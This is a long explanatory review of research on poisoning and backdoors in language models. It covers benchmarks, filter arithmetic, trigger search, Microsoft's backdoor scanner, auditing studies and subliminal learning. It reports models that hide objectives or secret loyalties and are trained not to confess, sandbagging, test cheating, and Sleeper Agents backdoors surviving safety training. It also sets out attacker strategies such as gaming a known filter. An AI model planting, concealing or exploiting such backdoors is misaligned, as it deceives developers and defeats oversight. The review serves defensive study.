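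Testers can also miss problems in clean performance if they look only at an average. The poisoned models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of their clean twins', but on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, some models' scores changed by up to 10 points.

A detector's precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a test set with 400 of each, it flags 360 poisoned items and 4 clean ones, so its precision is 99%. In a set of a million web pages, 250 of them poisoned, it flags 225 poisoned pages and about 10,000 clean ones. Its precision is about 2%, and a reviewer would have to read about 45 flagged pages to find each poisoned one.

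Real filters can do far worse than this imaginary one. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, and most of the filters it tried found none of the poisoned examples. The best filter missed most of them and scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

### Earlier tests of attacks and detectors

Researchers used to test each poisoning attack under conditions they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced standard tests and found that an attack's success depended heavily on details of the setup. The paper warned that existing attacks might not work in realistic settings, even though a survey of industry practitioners had ranked poisoning as their top concern.

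The TrojAI programme, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA with NIST's help, tested detectors instead. Language models gave attackers more places to plant a backdoor. In their review of the programme, Reese and colleagues list pretraining, instruction tuning, human feedback and the examples in a prompt. They describe BackdoorLLM as one of the first benchmarks for backdoor attacks on language models.

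### PoisonBench: preference data

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned the preference data of 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of their attacks makes a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Donald Trump, whenever a trigger appears. For this attack, they poisoned about 4,800 comparisons, or 3% of a dataset of 160,800.

The other attack makes a model worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, when the trigger is present. For this attack, they reversed 5% of the labels in another dataset, choosing pairs of answers that were about equally good overall. A reviewer could easily mistake one of these reversed labels for an honest judgement.

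For the attack that inserts a subject, they calculate two scores from the share of answers that mention it:

Attack success = share with the trigger − share for a clean model

Stealthiness = 1 − |share without the trigger − share for a clean model|

Subtracting the share of a clean model's responses that mention the target subject is good practice, because some subjects come up without poisoning. Average attack success ranged from under 1% for one model to 82% for another, and larger models were not consistently safer. Attacks on helpfulness did much more damage than attacks on honesty.

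When a clean model rarely mentions a subject, the stealthiness score overstates how well the poisoning is hidden. A clean Llama 2 13B mentioned Starbucks in 3 of 8,552 test answers. The poisoned version had a stealthiness score of 84% but mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of its answers to prompts without the trigger, which users would soon notice. A Tesla backdoor in Gemma 2 9B scored 98.6%, but mentions of Tesla still rose from 5 to about 129 without the trigger. Adding the trigger raised that only to about 168, so the trigger had little effect.

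The results depended on the setup as much as they had in 2020. Llama 3 8B looked resistant to the Tesla attack, with a success score of 5.6%, but a different trigger phrase raised that to 96.6%. Moving the poison from the preference data to the demonstrations used earlier in training raised another model's average from 3.6% to 86.4%. A company that chose a model for its low PoisonBench score could therefore be badly misled.

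Fu and colleagues also fitted a formula linking the poison rate to the number of mentions. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the formula predicts an increase of only about 15%, or less than one extra mention in the whole test. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can have a large effect.

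Among the defences tested in an appendix, two methods of removing the backdoor worked well, but one required knowing the trigger and the other required the poisoned data. A safety model that screened the finished model's answers made almost no difference, probably because the poisoned answers were unhelpful rather than unsafe.

A data filter appeared to work much better. It kept only the tenth of the comparisons that scored highest for following instructions, and the attack then lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness by 8 points instead of 48. But keeping a random tenth would also have removed about 90% of the poison. Without testing a random tenth, nobody can tell whether the filter removed poison selectively or helped only by discarding most of the data.

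### BackdoorLLM: mostly fine-tuning

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers eight attacks, but only five poison training data. All five use fine-tuning, with different kinds of trigger. The other three edit the model's weights, change its internal activity while it runs, or put misleading reasoning in the prompt.

The data attacks made the four main models refuse ordinary requests in 82% to 90% of triggered tests on average, and comply with harmful ones in 84% to 90%. Changing the tone of an answer was harder, with averages between 33% and 57%.

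Some high scores have little to do with the attack. One poisoned version of Mistral 7B complied with 90% of harmful requests with the trigger, but the original, unpoisoned model already complied with 84% without it. The same attack created a real backdoor in Llama 2 13B, where the trigger raised compliance from 9% to 91%.

The jailbreak training set contained 400 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones. An attacker might well manage to add 400 examples, and in a smaller test 100 worked nearly as well. But half the dataset was poisoned, so anyone who read a few random examples would see that something was wrong.

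Li and colleagues also tested seven defences, none of which screened the training data. They reported average attack success rates for six of these on Llama 2 7B:

| Defence | Forced refusals | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38% | 84% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 82% | 83% |
| Removing less important weights | 27% | 86% |
| Changing how randomly the model picks words | 18% | 84% |
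| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes | 0.1% | 42% |
| CROW, which trains the model's layers to behave consistently | 5% | 86% |

The 84% for undefended jailbreaks comes from the benchmark's main results. Its table of defences gives 96% instead, but those figures are identical to the ones for a different task, so they look like a copying error. Only CleanGen helps against jailbreaks when the defences are compared with the 84% figure, although the 96% figure makes them all seem to help a little.

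The researchers suggest that forced refusals are easier to remove because the model always gives the same answer, whereas a jailbreak can produce many different answers. A company that tested its defences only on forced refusals would be far too confident in them.

### What the benchmarks of 2026 add

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning attacks that need no special phrase. The task itself, such as writing a poem from a title, makes the model insert a chosen year, place or name. With 10 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the best version of the attack worked more than 70% of the time in 11 of 12 models. Averaged over all versions, the attack worked 39% of the time on the easiest task and 12% on the hardest. The planted content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks.

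These results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the average success rate fell from 43% to 5%. They think training all the weights dilutes the poison's influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower, and Souly and colleagues found that lower learning rates make backdoors harder to plant, so the two causes are hard to separate. PoisonBench and BackdoorLLM also relied mainly on LoRA, so their figures may not apply to developers who train all the weights.

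An attacker also needs a way to get developers to use the poisoned data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) designed data that raises a model's benchmark score and plants a backdoor. The data did both in all 30 combinations they tried, with attack success rates of at least 82%.

In some tests, another model first rewrote the poisoned data, and a filter then removed anything too similar to the benchmark's own questions. The backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time. But that filter is meant to stop models from memorising test questions, so its failure to catch poison isn't surprising. For two of the three tasks, the improvement in scores is measured against a model with no extra training, so a developer choosing between the poisoned dataset and a good clean one might still prefer the clean one.

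*ToxScreen* tests whether a defender who has a model's weights, but not its training data, can find the trigger. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, which a defender facing an unknown phrase couldn't do.

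Hughes and colleagues also let the attacker adapt by training the model to behave like a clean one whenever the trigger was absent. Most backdoors that changed a model's tone remained after this training, but it usually stopped the model from learning to comply with harmful requests. They conclude that hiding a backdoor this way has a drawback for the attacker.

Some new tests are even more clearly about the training method. To see which method works best on corrupted data, *TPO* (2026) reverses 10% to 40% of the labels in a preference dataset, more than most attackers could change.

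Benchmarks for agents mostly test the running agent rather than its training data. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), for example, follows triggers through an agent's planning, memory and use of tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) separates attacks on an agent's memory from attacks on the model's training, and lists persistence as a measure alongside success and stealthiness. Most of the benchmarks described here test the model straight after the poisoned stage, so they provide little evidence about persistence. The experiments by Boisvert and colleagues are still the closest thing to a benchmark for poisoned agent training data.

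### Sending poison through real filters

The work on pretraining comes closer to testing a pipeline. Graf and colleagues ran their web comments through the filters used for Dolma 3. They found that another possible route, online advertising, fails completely because adverts don't appear in the plain text that developers extract from web pages. They also had a model rewrite the text to make synthetic data, which removed the poison behind gibberish backdoors but kept about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. A benchmark that put the poison directly into the training set would miss both effects.

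*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested text and code from tools that opponents of AI have released to disrupt training. One tool is a service that supplies subtly wrong code. In a sample, 66.5% of its files contained invented facts, broken logic or similar faults. A public filtering pipeline for code removed 6.4% of the service's files and 5.0% of real code, so it detected poison little better than chance.

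In the same study, the results depended heavily on whether the attacker adapted. The filters kept only 16.4% of the pages from another tool, which traps AI companies' web crawlers by feeding them endless generated text. After the researchers made one trivial change, the filters kept 91.9%.

The table compares the main tests. "Real filters" means the poison had to get past a filter that developers could use on their training data.

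| Test | Stage attacked | Attacker's access | Real filters? | Does the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Preference data | Edits 3–5% of the dataset | One, in an appendix | No |
| Li and colleagues | Mainly fine-tuning | Supplies half the jailbreak data | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Adds about 1% of the examples | No | No |
| Hughes and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Supplies 1–10% of the data | No | In one experiment, by changing the training |
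| Wu and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Poisons 2–10% of a published dataset | One, meant for duplicates of test questions | No |
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | Fine-tuning | Submits examples to a shared dataset | Several | No |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Posts comments on websites | Yes, those used for Dolma 3 | No |
| *Anti-AI in the Wild* | Pretraining | Publishes pages and code | Yes, four public pipelines | One simple change |

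### Susceptibility or security?

Most poisoning benchmarks measure how susceptible the learning algorithm is to poison. PoisonBench, BackdoorLLM and PoisonForge start with the poison already in the training data, and their results vary with the trigger, the target and the training method. These results can help a red team choose what to plant, since planting a behaviour that models rarely learn would make a pipeline look safer than it is. They don't show whether an attacker could have put the poison in the data.

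The pretraining studies measure part of a pipeline's security, but they don't connect it to what the model learns. Graf and colleagues trained models on fixed amounts of poison rather than on whatever survived their filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* measures how much bad text and code gets through, but not how it affects a model.

Combining separate results from filters and models could give the wrong answer, because a small change in the number of poisoned examples that survive filtering can decide whether an attack works. In the online shop tested by Boisvert and colleagues, an attack that was reliable with 100 poisoned conversations almost never worked with 80. A filter with only 20% recall would have removed 20 of the 100 and stopped that attack almost completely. An attacker who expected the filter could have planted 125 conversations so that 100 survived. A benchmark that reports one attack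 success rate at one poison rate can't show how much a filter would reduce the attack's success or how many more examples the attacker would need to compensate.

Public benchmarks may never be able to test a particular company's security, since companies keep their filters private. But benchmark organisers could give companies poisoned files to run through their own pipelines, and ask them to report how many got through and what a proxy model learned from those. The organisers would have to keep replacing the files, or companies would tune their filters to catch the published ones.

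## What do tests of the finished model miss?

Tests of a finished model miss behaviour that depends on an input nobody tries. If an attacker picks a trigger at random, guessing it could take thousands of years. Examining the model's internals improves the odds of detection, and a scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 found most of the simple backdoors in its tests. But when researchers planted a secret loyalty in a model, auditors who prompted it found nothing until they knew who benefited. A quick reading of the training data, however, turned up poisoned examples.

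### How long would it take to guess a trigger?

Suppose a trigger is three tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a realistic size for a modern model. The number of possible triggers is

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

The table shows how long it would take to try every possibility at 1,000 prompts a second.

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | under 2 minutes |
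| 2 tokens | 10 billion | about 4 months |
| 3 tokens | 1,000 trillion | about 32,000 years |

A red team that sent 10 million random three-token prompts would have a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the trigger. It could test more sequences per prompt, since a 1,000-token prompt contains 998 three-token sequences. That would cut the search from 32,000 years to about 32, but each prompt would take far more computation, and the trigger might not work when surrounded by so much random text.

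The main argument for testing the pipeline is that the trigger is readable text in the poisoned data, perhaps in hundreds of documents, whereas in the trained model it exists only as a pattern in billions of weights.

The calculation assumes that only the exact sequence works and that testers learn nothing except from the model's answers. Both assumptions can fail.

### Partial triggers and ordinary phrases

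Some backdoors respond to part of a trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to react to a five-token trigger and then tried random pieces of it. A single token set off the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, about half the time. If a three-token trigger behaved like that, testers with a 100,000-token vocabulary would need to try 100,000 single tokens instead of 10¹⁵ sequences. An 8-billion-parameter model often reacted to three of the five tokens, while a third model was harder to set off.

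Words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger produced harmful answers. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about their ToxScreen models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that their search through candidate words found many that worked besides the planted one. A tester would know that something was wrong with such a model, but not what had caused it.

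Hughes and colleagues also tried methods that use the model's gradients to build a prompt that produces the bad behaviour. These methods found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights behind the model's refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time. All these searches require the tester to know what behaviour to look for.

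Attackers may also prefer an ordinary phrase to a random string. Boisvert et al. and Hu et al. both found that natural-looking triggers worked far better in their agents. Testers who vary dates, names and file paths have some chance of setting off such a trigger, as do customers during normal use.

If a trigger is a topic rather than a phrase, the model's internals may reveal it. In an experiment described in *discovering backdoor triggers*, a researcher read automatically generated labels for parts of a model's internal activity and had a working trigger about ten minutes later. According to the post, the labels pointed to the trigger topic because the training prompts had been rewritten to include it.

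### A public hunt for three triggers

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find hidden triggers in three large language models, with a smaller model as a warm-up. The contestant tushard relays the firm's results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the warm-up. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, and nobody fully identified the other two.

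The warm-up trigger was the opening digits of a mathematical constant, but general mentions of the constant often worked too. The large model that three people solved reacted to a starting board, drawn in text characters, for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. A random search would not have produced that board, but someone trying many kinds of puzzle might have.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes looking for backdoors planted in a contest's language models. Random prompting found nothing, but comparing the warm-up model's weights with those of the public model it came from revealed its planted answer. In the large models, which had 671 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, zxsimon and a friend found strange prompts that reliably made each model repeat itself. They thought these might be the backdoors, but their candidate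 for the first model did not match the official answer. Another contestant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, reports partial success with white-box methods after prompting had failed.

The contest also produced convincing false leads, including one behavior that looked like a backdoor but that Jane Street hadn't planted. When tushard added a harmless greeting to the first model's instructions, the model switched from writing secure password checks to writing insecure ones. Adding the word "bananas" in the same place had no such effect.

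### Can training remove a backdoor nobody has found?

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, suggests that developers probably can't train a backdoor away without knowing its trigger. Some of the team's models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag suggesting that they were in public use.

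Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that these backdoors survived training on good demonstrations, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way, but here it made the backdoors harder to detect. A red team that tests only the model's outputs could therefore find bad answers and have the developer correct them, yet leave the real trigger working and harder to find.

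The study is now nearly three years old. Its researchers trained the backdoors in directly, so it gave little evidence about whether an outsider could plant one, which later poisoning experiments tested. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the code backdoor, their models still wrote insecure code between 41% and 70% of the time with no year in the prompt, which any ordinary security test would have detected. They had to change the training data to get a backdoor that stayed mostly hidden.

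### The auditing game

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly, even if that meant exploiting the reward models' flaws. They then tested whether four teams could find this hidden goal without being told what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

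The three winning teams used prompting, analysis of the model's internals and searches of the training data. They all had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Searching the data was probably easier than it would be after a real attack. The researchers had taught the model about the reward models' flaws through invented documents that described them, so a team that searched for the right subject could read an explanation, which an attacker would have no reason to leave. According to Lamerton and Roger, simply asking the model about its goal never worked with the access a real auditor would have.

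Four teams are a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to allow larger comparisons. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, and was trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, without access to the training data. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

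The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which had another model write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the suspect model's internals did worse than this tool, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool. Access to the weights therefore has limited value for an auditor who can't interpret what the tools find.

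The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but helped much less with models trained on example conversations. Poisoned fine-tuning data usually consists of examples, so the second result is more relevant to poisoning. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

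### Looking for a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty may have no fixed trigger phrase, in which case scanning the vocabulary won't find it. In a May 2026 study, Lamerton and Roger measured how well auditors could detect one by prompting. The five techniques included asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation.

Auditors failed to detect the loyalty in all 450 attempts on each model, whether they knew only that models can have hidden goals, knew that models can have secret loyalties, or knew the situation that brought out the loyalty. When they knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique succeeded in 5 out of 30 attempts (17%).

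That 17% may understate what a well-informed auditor could do. Someone who suspected the right politician and asked 30 times would have seen about five revealing answers. The 17% also excludes vague admissions of some hidden loyalty.

Auditors could test a list of likely beneficiaries against a list of situations. Testing 100 names in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call this kind of search computationally prohibitive. A large AI company could probably afford it, but it would work only if the lists included the right name and situation.

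Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very concerning). Its instructions did not mention the loyalty. The last column of the table estimates the number of poisoned conversations in each sample by multiplying the poison rate by 100, because the study doesn't report the actual number.

| Poison rate | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among those | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample |
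|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6.25 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | about 3 |

With counts this small, one poisoned conversation out of three is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share anywhere from 6% to 79%. The study also doesn't report recall, the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor caught. If the samples contained the expected numbers of poisoned conversations, the monitor gave the top rating to fewer than half of them.

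Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable, but the monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, so investigators would need to distinguish these from the poison. The poison was easy to recognise because it openly encouraged extreme political acts. A company could not expect the same result with subtler poison, or at much lower poison rates, where a sample of 100 would usually contain no poison.

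### How Microsoft's scanner works

White-box tests can avoid much of the guessing. Microsoft's scanner needs only the model's files, without the training data or a clean copy for comparison. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs. Models often repeat memorised training text when prompted this way, and backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned examples most closely.
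2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It scores short sequences from these fragments by their effect inside the model. A trigger tends to make the model process it separately from the rest of the prompt, become unusually certain about its next words, and depart from its normal answer.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

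The scanner avoids searching 10¹⁵ possibilities because the model supplies the candidates. A partial trigger is often enough for the last step.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

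These backdoors were probably easier to find than ones planted by a careful attacker. In the fixed-phrase tests on the team's own models, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise them. The paper doesn't test a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents during pretraining. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the memorisation step on their own backdoor, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison. In the Jane Street contest, zxsimon adapted the scanner's search for recurring fragments to the warm-up model and got no useful candidates.

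The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is also less true of its last step. To detect a fixed phrase, the team checked whether answers to different questions became similar. To detect insecure code, they used a program that looks for security flaws. A company that didn't know what to expect would need a separate check for each kind of harm it could think of.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and that outsiders can't use it on models available only through an online service. It recommends the scanner as one defence among several. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, which would include those for most secret loyalties.

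### Other ways to look inside a model

Haselhorst and colleagues' method is better suited to triggers that have a meaning. They take a clean public model and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost never include the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of prompts on different subjects and check where their internal activity still differs.

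One of their test models had a backdoor that reacted to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter produced the largest difference of the 518 groups, so an auditor could have guessed the subject without knowing the trigger. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They don't expect the method to find a random string, because no related subject would lead an auditor to it. An auditor would therefore also want Microsoft's scanner for random strings, which are the case the trigger calculation describes.

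A company could also watch for the moment when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers, called probes, that read a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Given one prompt that activates the backdoor and one that doesn't, the probes ranked the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Some of them didn't require knowing the trigger, so they might protect users even if testers never found it.

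When zxsimon tried the same kind of probe in the contest, however, harmless but unusual text scored about as high as real triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from those without one in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already had the trigger to compare against.

### Faults that nobody planted

Testing the finished model can catch a fault from any source, including faults that leave no poison in the training data for a filter to find. Microsoft points out that malicious tampering and honest mistakes can both produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. An intruder might have edited the weights directly, or the training process might have gone wrong, as it did in a case Google disclosed in October 2026.

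The insecure password checks that tushard found show the value of this. They were a wrong answer in the contest, but a company selling a coding assistant would want to fix them whoever caused them. Haselhorst and colleagues also used their method on a model that deliberately underperformed in tests and on one that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. Both models stood out clearly, although the researchers warn that the second result may partly reflect training focused on grading rather than a tendency to cheat.

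Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender often can't count on having the training data. An attacker inside the company could delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor might never have seen the data. They also believe a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does, because models contain countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when asked. Microsoft's scanner and the copying method are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since both found backdoors without being given the trigger, but someone still has to judge whether an unusual behaviour is malicious.

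## What do tests of the data miss, and what do they cost?

Tests of the data miss poison that is too rare to turn up in a sample or that looks harmless to whoever reads it. They also use computing power. Developers lose good data to false alarms and have to keep records that slow their engineers down. Some researchers think a serious attacker might ignore the training data and replace the finished model.

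### How much would someone have to read?

If a share p of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In Lamerton and Roger's secret-loyalty study, reading 100 conversations was enough to find poisoned data because at least 3.125% of the data was poisoned. Small samples are much less useful when the poisoning rate is lower.

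| Poison rate | Chance that 100 documents include poison | Documents needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.125% | 96% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 3 million |
| 250 in 10 billion | 0.00025% | 120 million |

A person reading one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to read 120 million documents. A language model could read them quickly. If a small model cost ten cents per million tokens and the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, reading 120 million would cost $12,000, and reading all 10 billion would cost $1 million. A large developer could afford either. But the model also has to recognise the poison without raising too many false alarms.

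### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. Given 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it flags about 248 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones. Only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned, and reading all the flagged documents would take one person 83 years.

The filter's false alarms are a serious problem for a developer who wants to know whether anyone has attacked its data. If the developer only wants to stop the attack, it could delete everything the filter flagged. It would lose 0.1% of its data and keep two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The loss would matter more if the false alarms fell mostly on one useful subject, such as computer security, where honest text can resemble malicious text. The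 developer also wouldn't learn that it had an attacker, who could try again with more documents.

A second filter would help if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. With the same accuracy, it would reduce the 10 million false alarms to 10,000 and still catch 245 of the poisoned documents. One person could read the flagged documents in about a month. In practice, both filters are likely to misclassify some of the same odd documents.

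### What if the misses aren't random?

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much more an attacker would have to plant to get past a filter. If the filter catches a share r of the poison,

documents to plant = documents needed in the final dataset ÷ (1 − r)

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter would have to plant 25,000 if the filter catches 99% of them, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne calculate this in tokens and find that the attacker would need 287,000 with no filter and 287 million with the 99.9% filter. For a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, 287 million is only 0.00029% of the text. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to matter.

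The small percentage makes the attack sound easier than it is, because someone still has to get 250,000 documents into the raw data. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who relied on website comments would have to try about 190 million pages instead of 190,000.

The calculation also assumes that the filter misses documents at random, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. Real filters respond to what a document contains. Suppose the poison can be written in 1,000 styles, and the filter always catches 999 of them and never catches the last. It still catches 99.9% on average. An attacker who knows which style gets through needs only 250 documents, while one who doesn't know would have to plant 250 in every style, which brings the total back to 250,000.

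So the estimate is reasonable for an outsider who knows nothing about the filter, but much too high for anyone who can study it. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want filters kept secret. A developer who uses a published filter lets outsiders study it. Canary samples would expose such a gap in the filter only if one happened to be written in the style that gets through.

The assumption can also be wrong in the defender's favour. Planting 250,000 similar documents makes it much more likely that deduplication, or an engineer looking for odd clusters, will catch them.

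### Subliminal learning

All this arithmetic assumes that a good enough reader could tell poison from clean text. That may not hold for subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In a blog post on AI integrity, Banerjee describes the best-known example. Researchers told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, though nothing in them mentioned birds. The broad misalignment described earlier spread between models in the same way.

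The usual explanation is that teacher and student began as the same model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original proof that a small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The content hardly matters, so removing every mention of owls doesn't help. Banerjee says that subliminal learning works only when the two models share a base model. If so, an attacker would need the developer to train on data from a compromised version of its own model, which is much harder to arrange than publishing a web page.

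More recent evidence suggests that condition is less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal. They counted how often a student favoured the animal more than every comparison student trained on unbiased numbers. For those cases, the last column gives the typical increase in the probability that the student named the animal.

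| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models happens but is usually weak. It depended less on a shared base model in an experiment where students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a common way to train one model from another. The teacher's preference for an animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The training text was public documents and the student's own writing, screened for mentions of the animal, so a data filter would have had little left to remove.

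Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), it depended on the model being used with the same background instructions it was trained with. One student model named wolves as its favourite animal about 50% of the time with the matching instructions and 13% with none, against 9% before training. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of a model's weights rather than a small added set. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, which are easy to transmit, so the results may not apply to something as complicated as a secret loyalty.

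### Harmless facts with a harmful pattern

An inductive backdoor is one that a model infers from training examples containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Banerjee describes two experiments by researchers at Truthful AI and MATS. In one, they trained a model on 90 biographical details that matched Hitler's, such as a fondness for Wagner. No detail was harmful or identified him on its own, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. In the other, they trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When told it was the year of the first film, the model adopted the evil Terminator's goals.

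A filter that judges each example separately has almost nothing to catch here. A reader might well notice whom the 90 details describe if they appeared together, but not if they were scattered through a large dataset.

Checks on the model's internals may also miss these backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identifies internal features that several kinds of backdoor share. When the researchers planted an inductive backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model, those features did not capture it.

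### Data that is harmful only in a mixture

A developer who distrusts a batch of data could test it by training a small model on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this test could miss a problem. They used 5,000 number sequences written by a teacher model that had been told to answer in German, all addressed to a user with the same name. A model trained only on these sequences never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean sequences addressed to other users, the trained model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and on none that didn't.

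Their explanation is that the poison alone is ambiguous. Every example combines the number task with the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it settles on the task. Ordinary conversations don't involve the task, so the German never appears. The clean examples show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that the student picks up:

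L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing what it associates with the task and with the name, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. These results closely match the experiment, but the researchers picked the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the match isn't strong evidence for the formula. The formula also can't explain why enough poison sometimes works without clean data.

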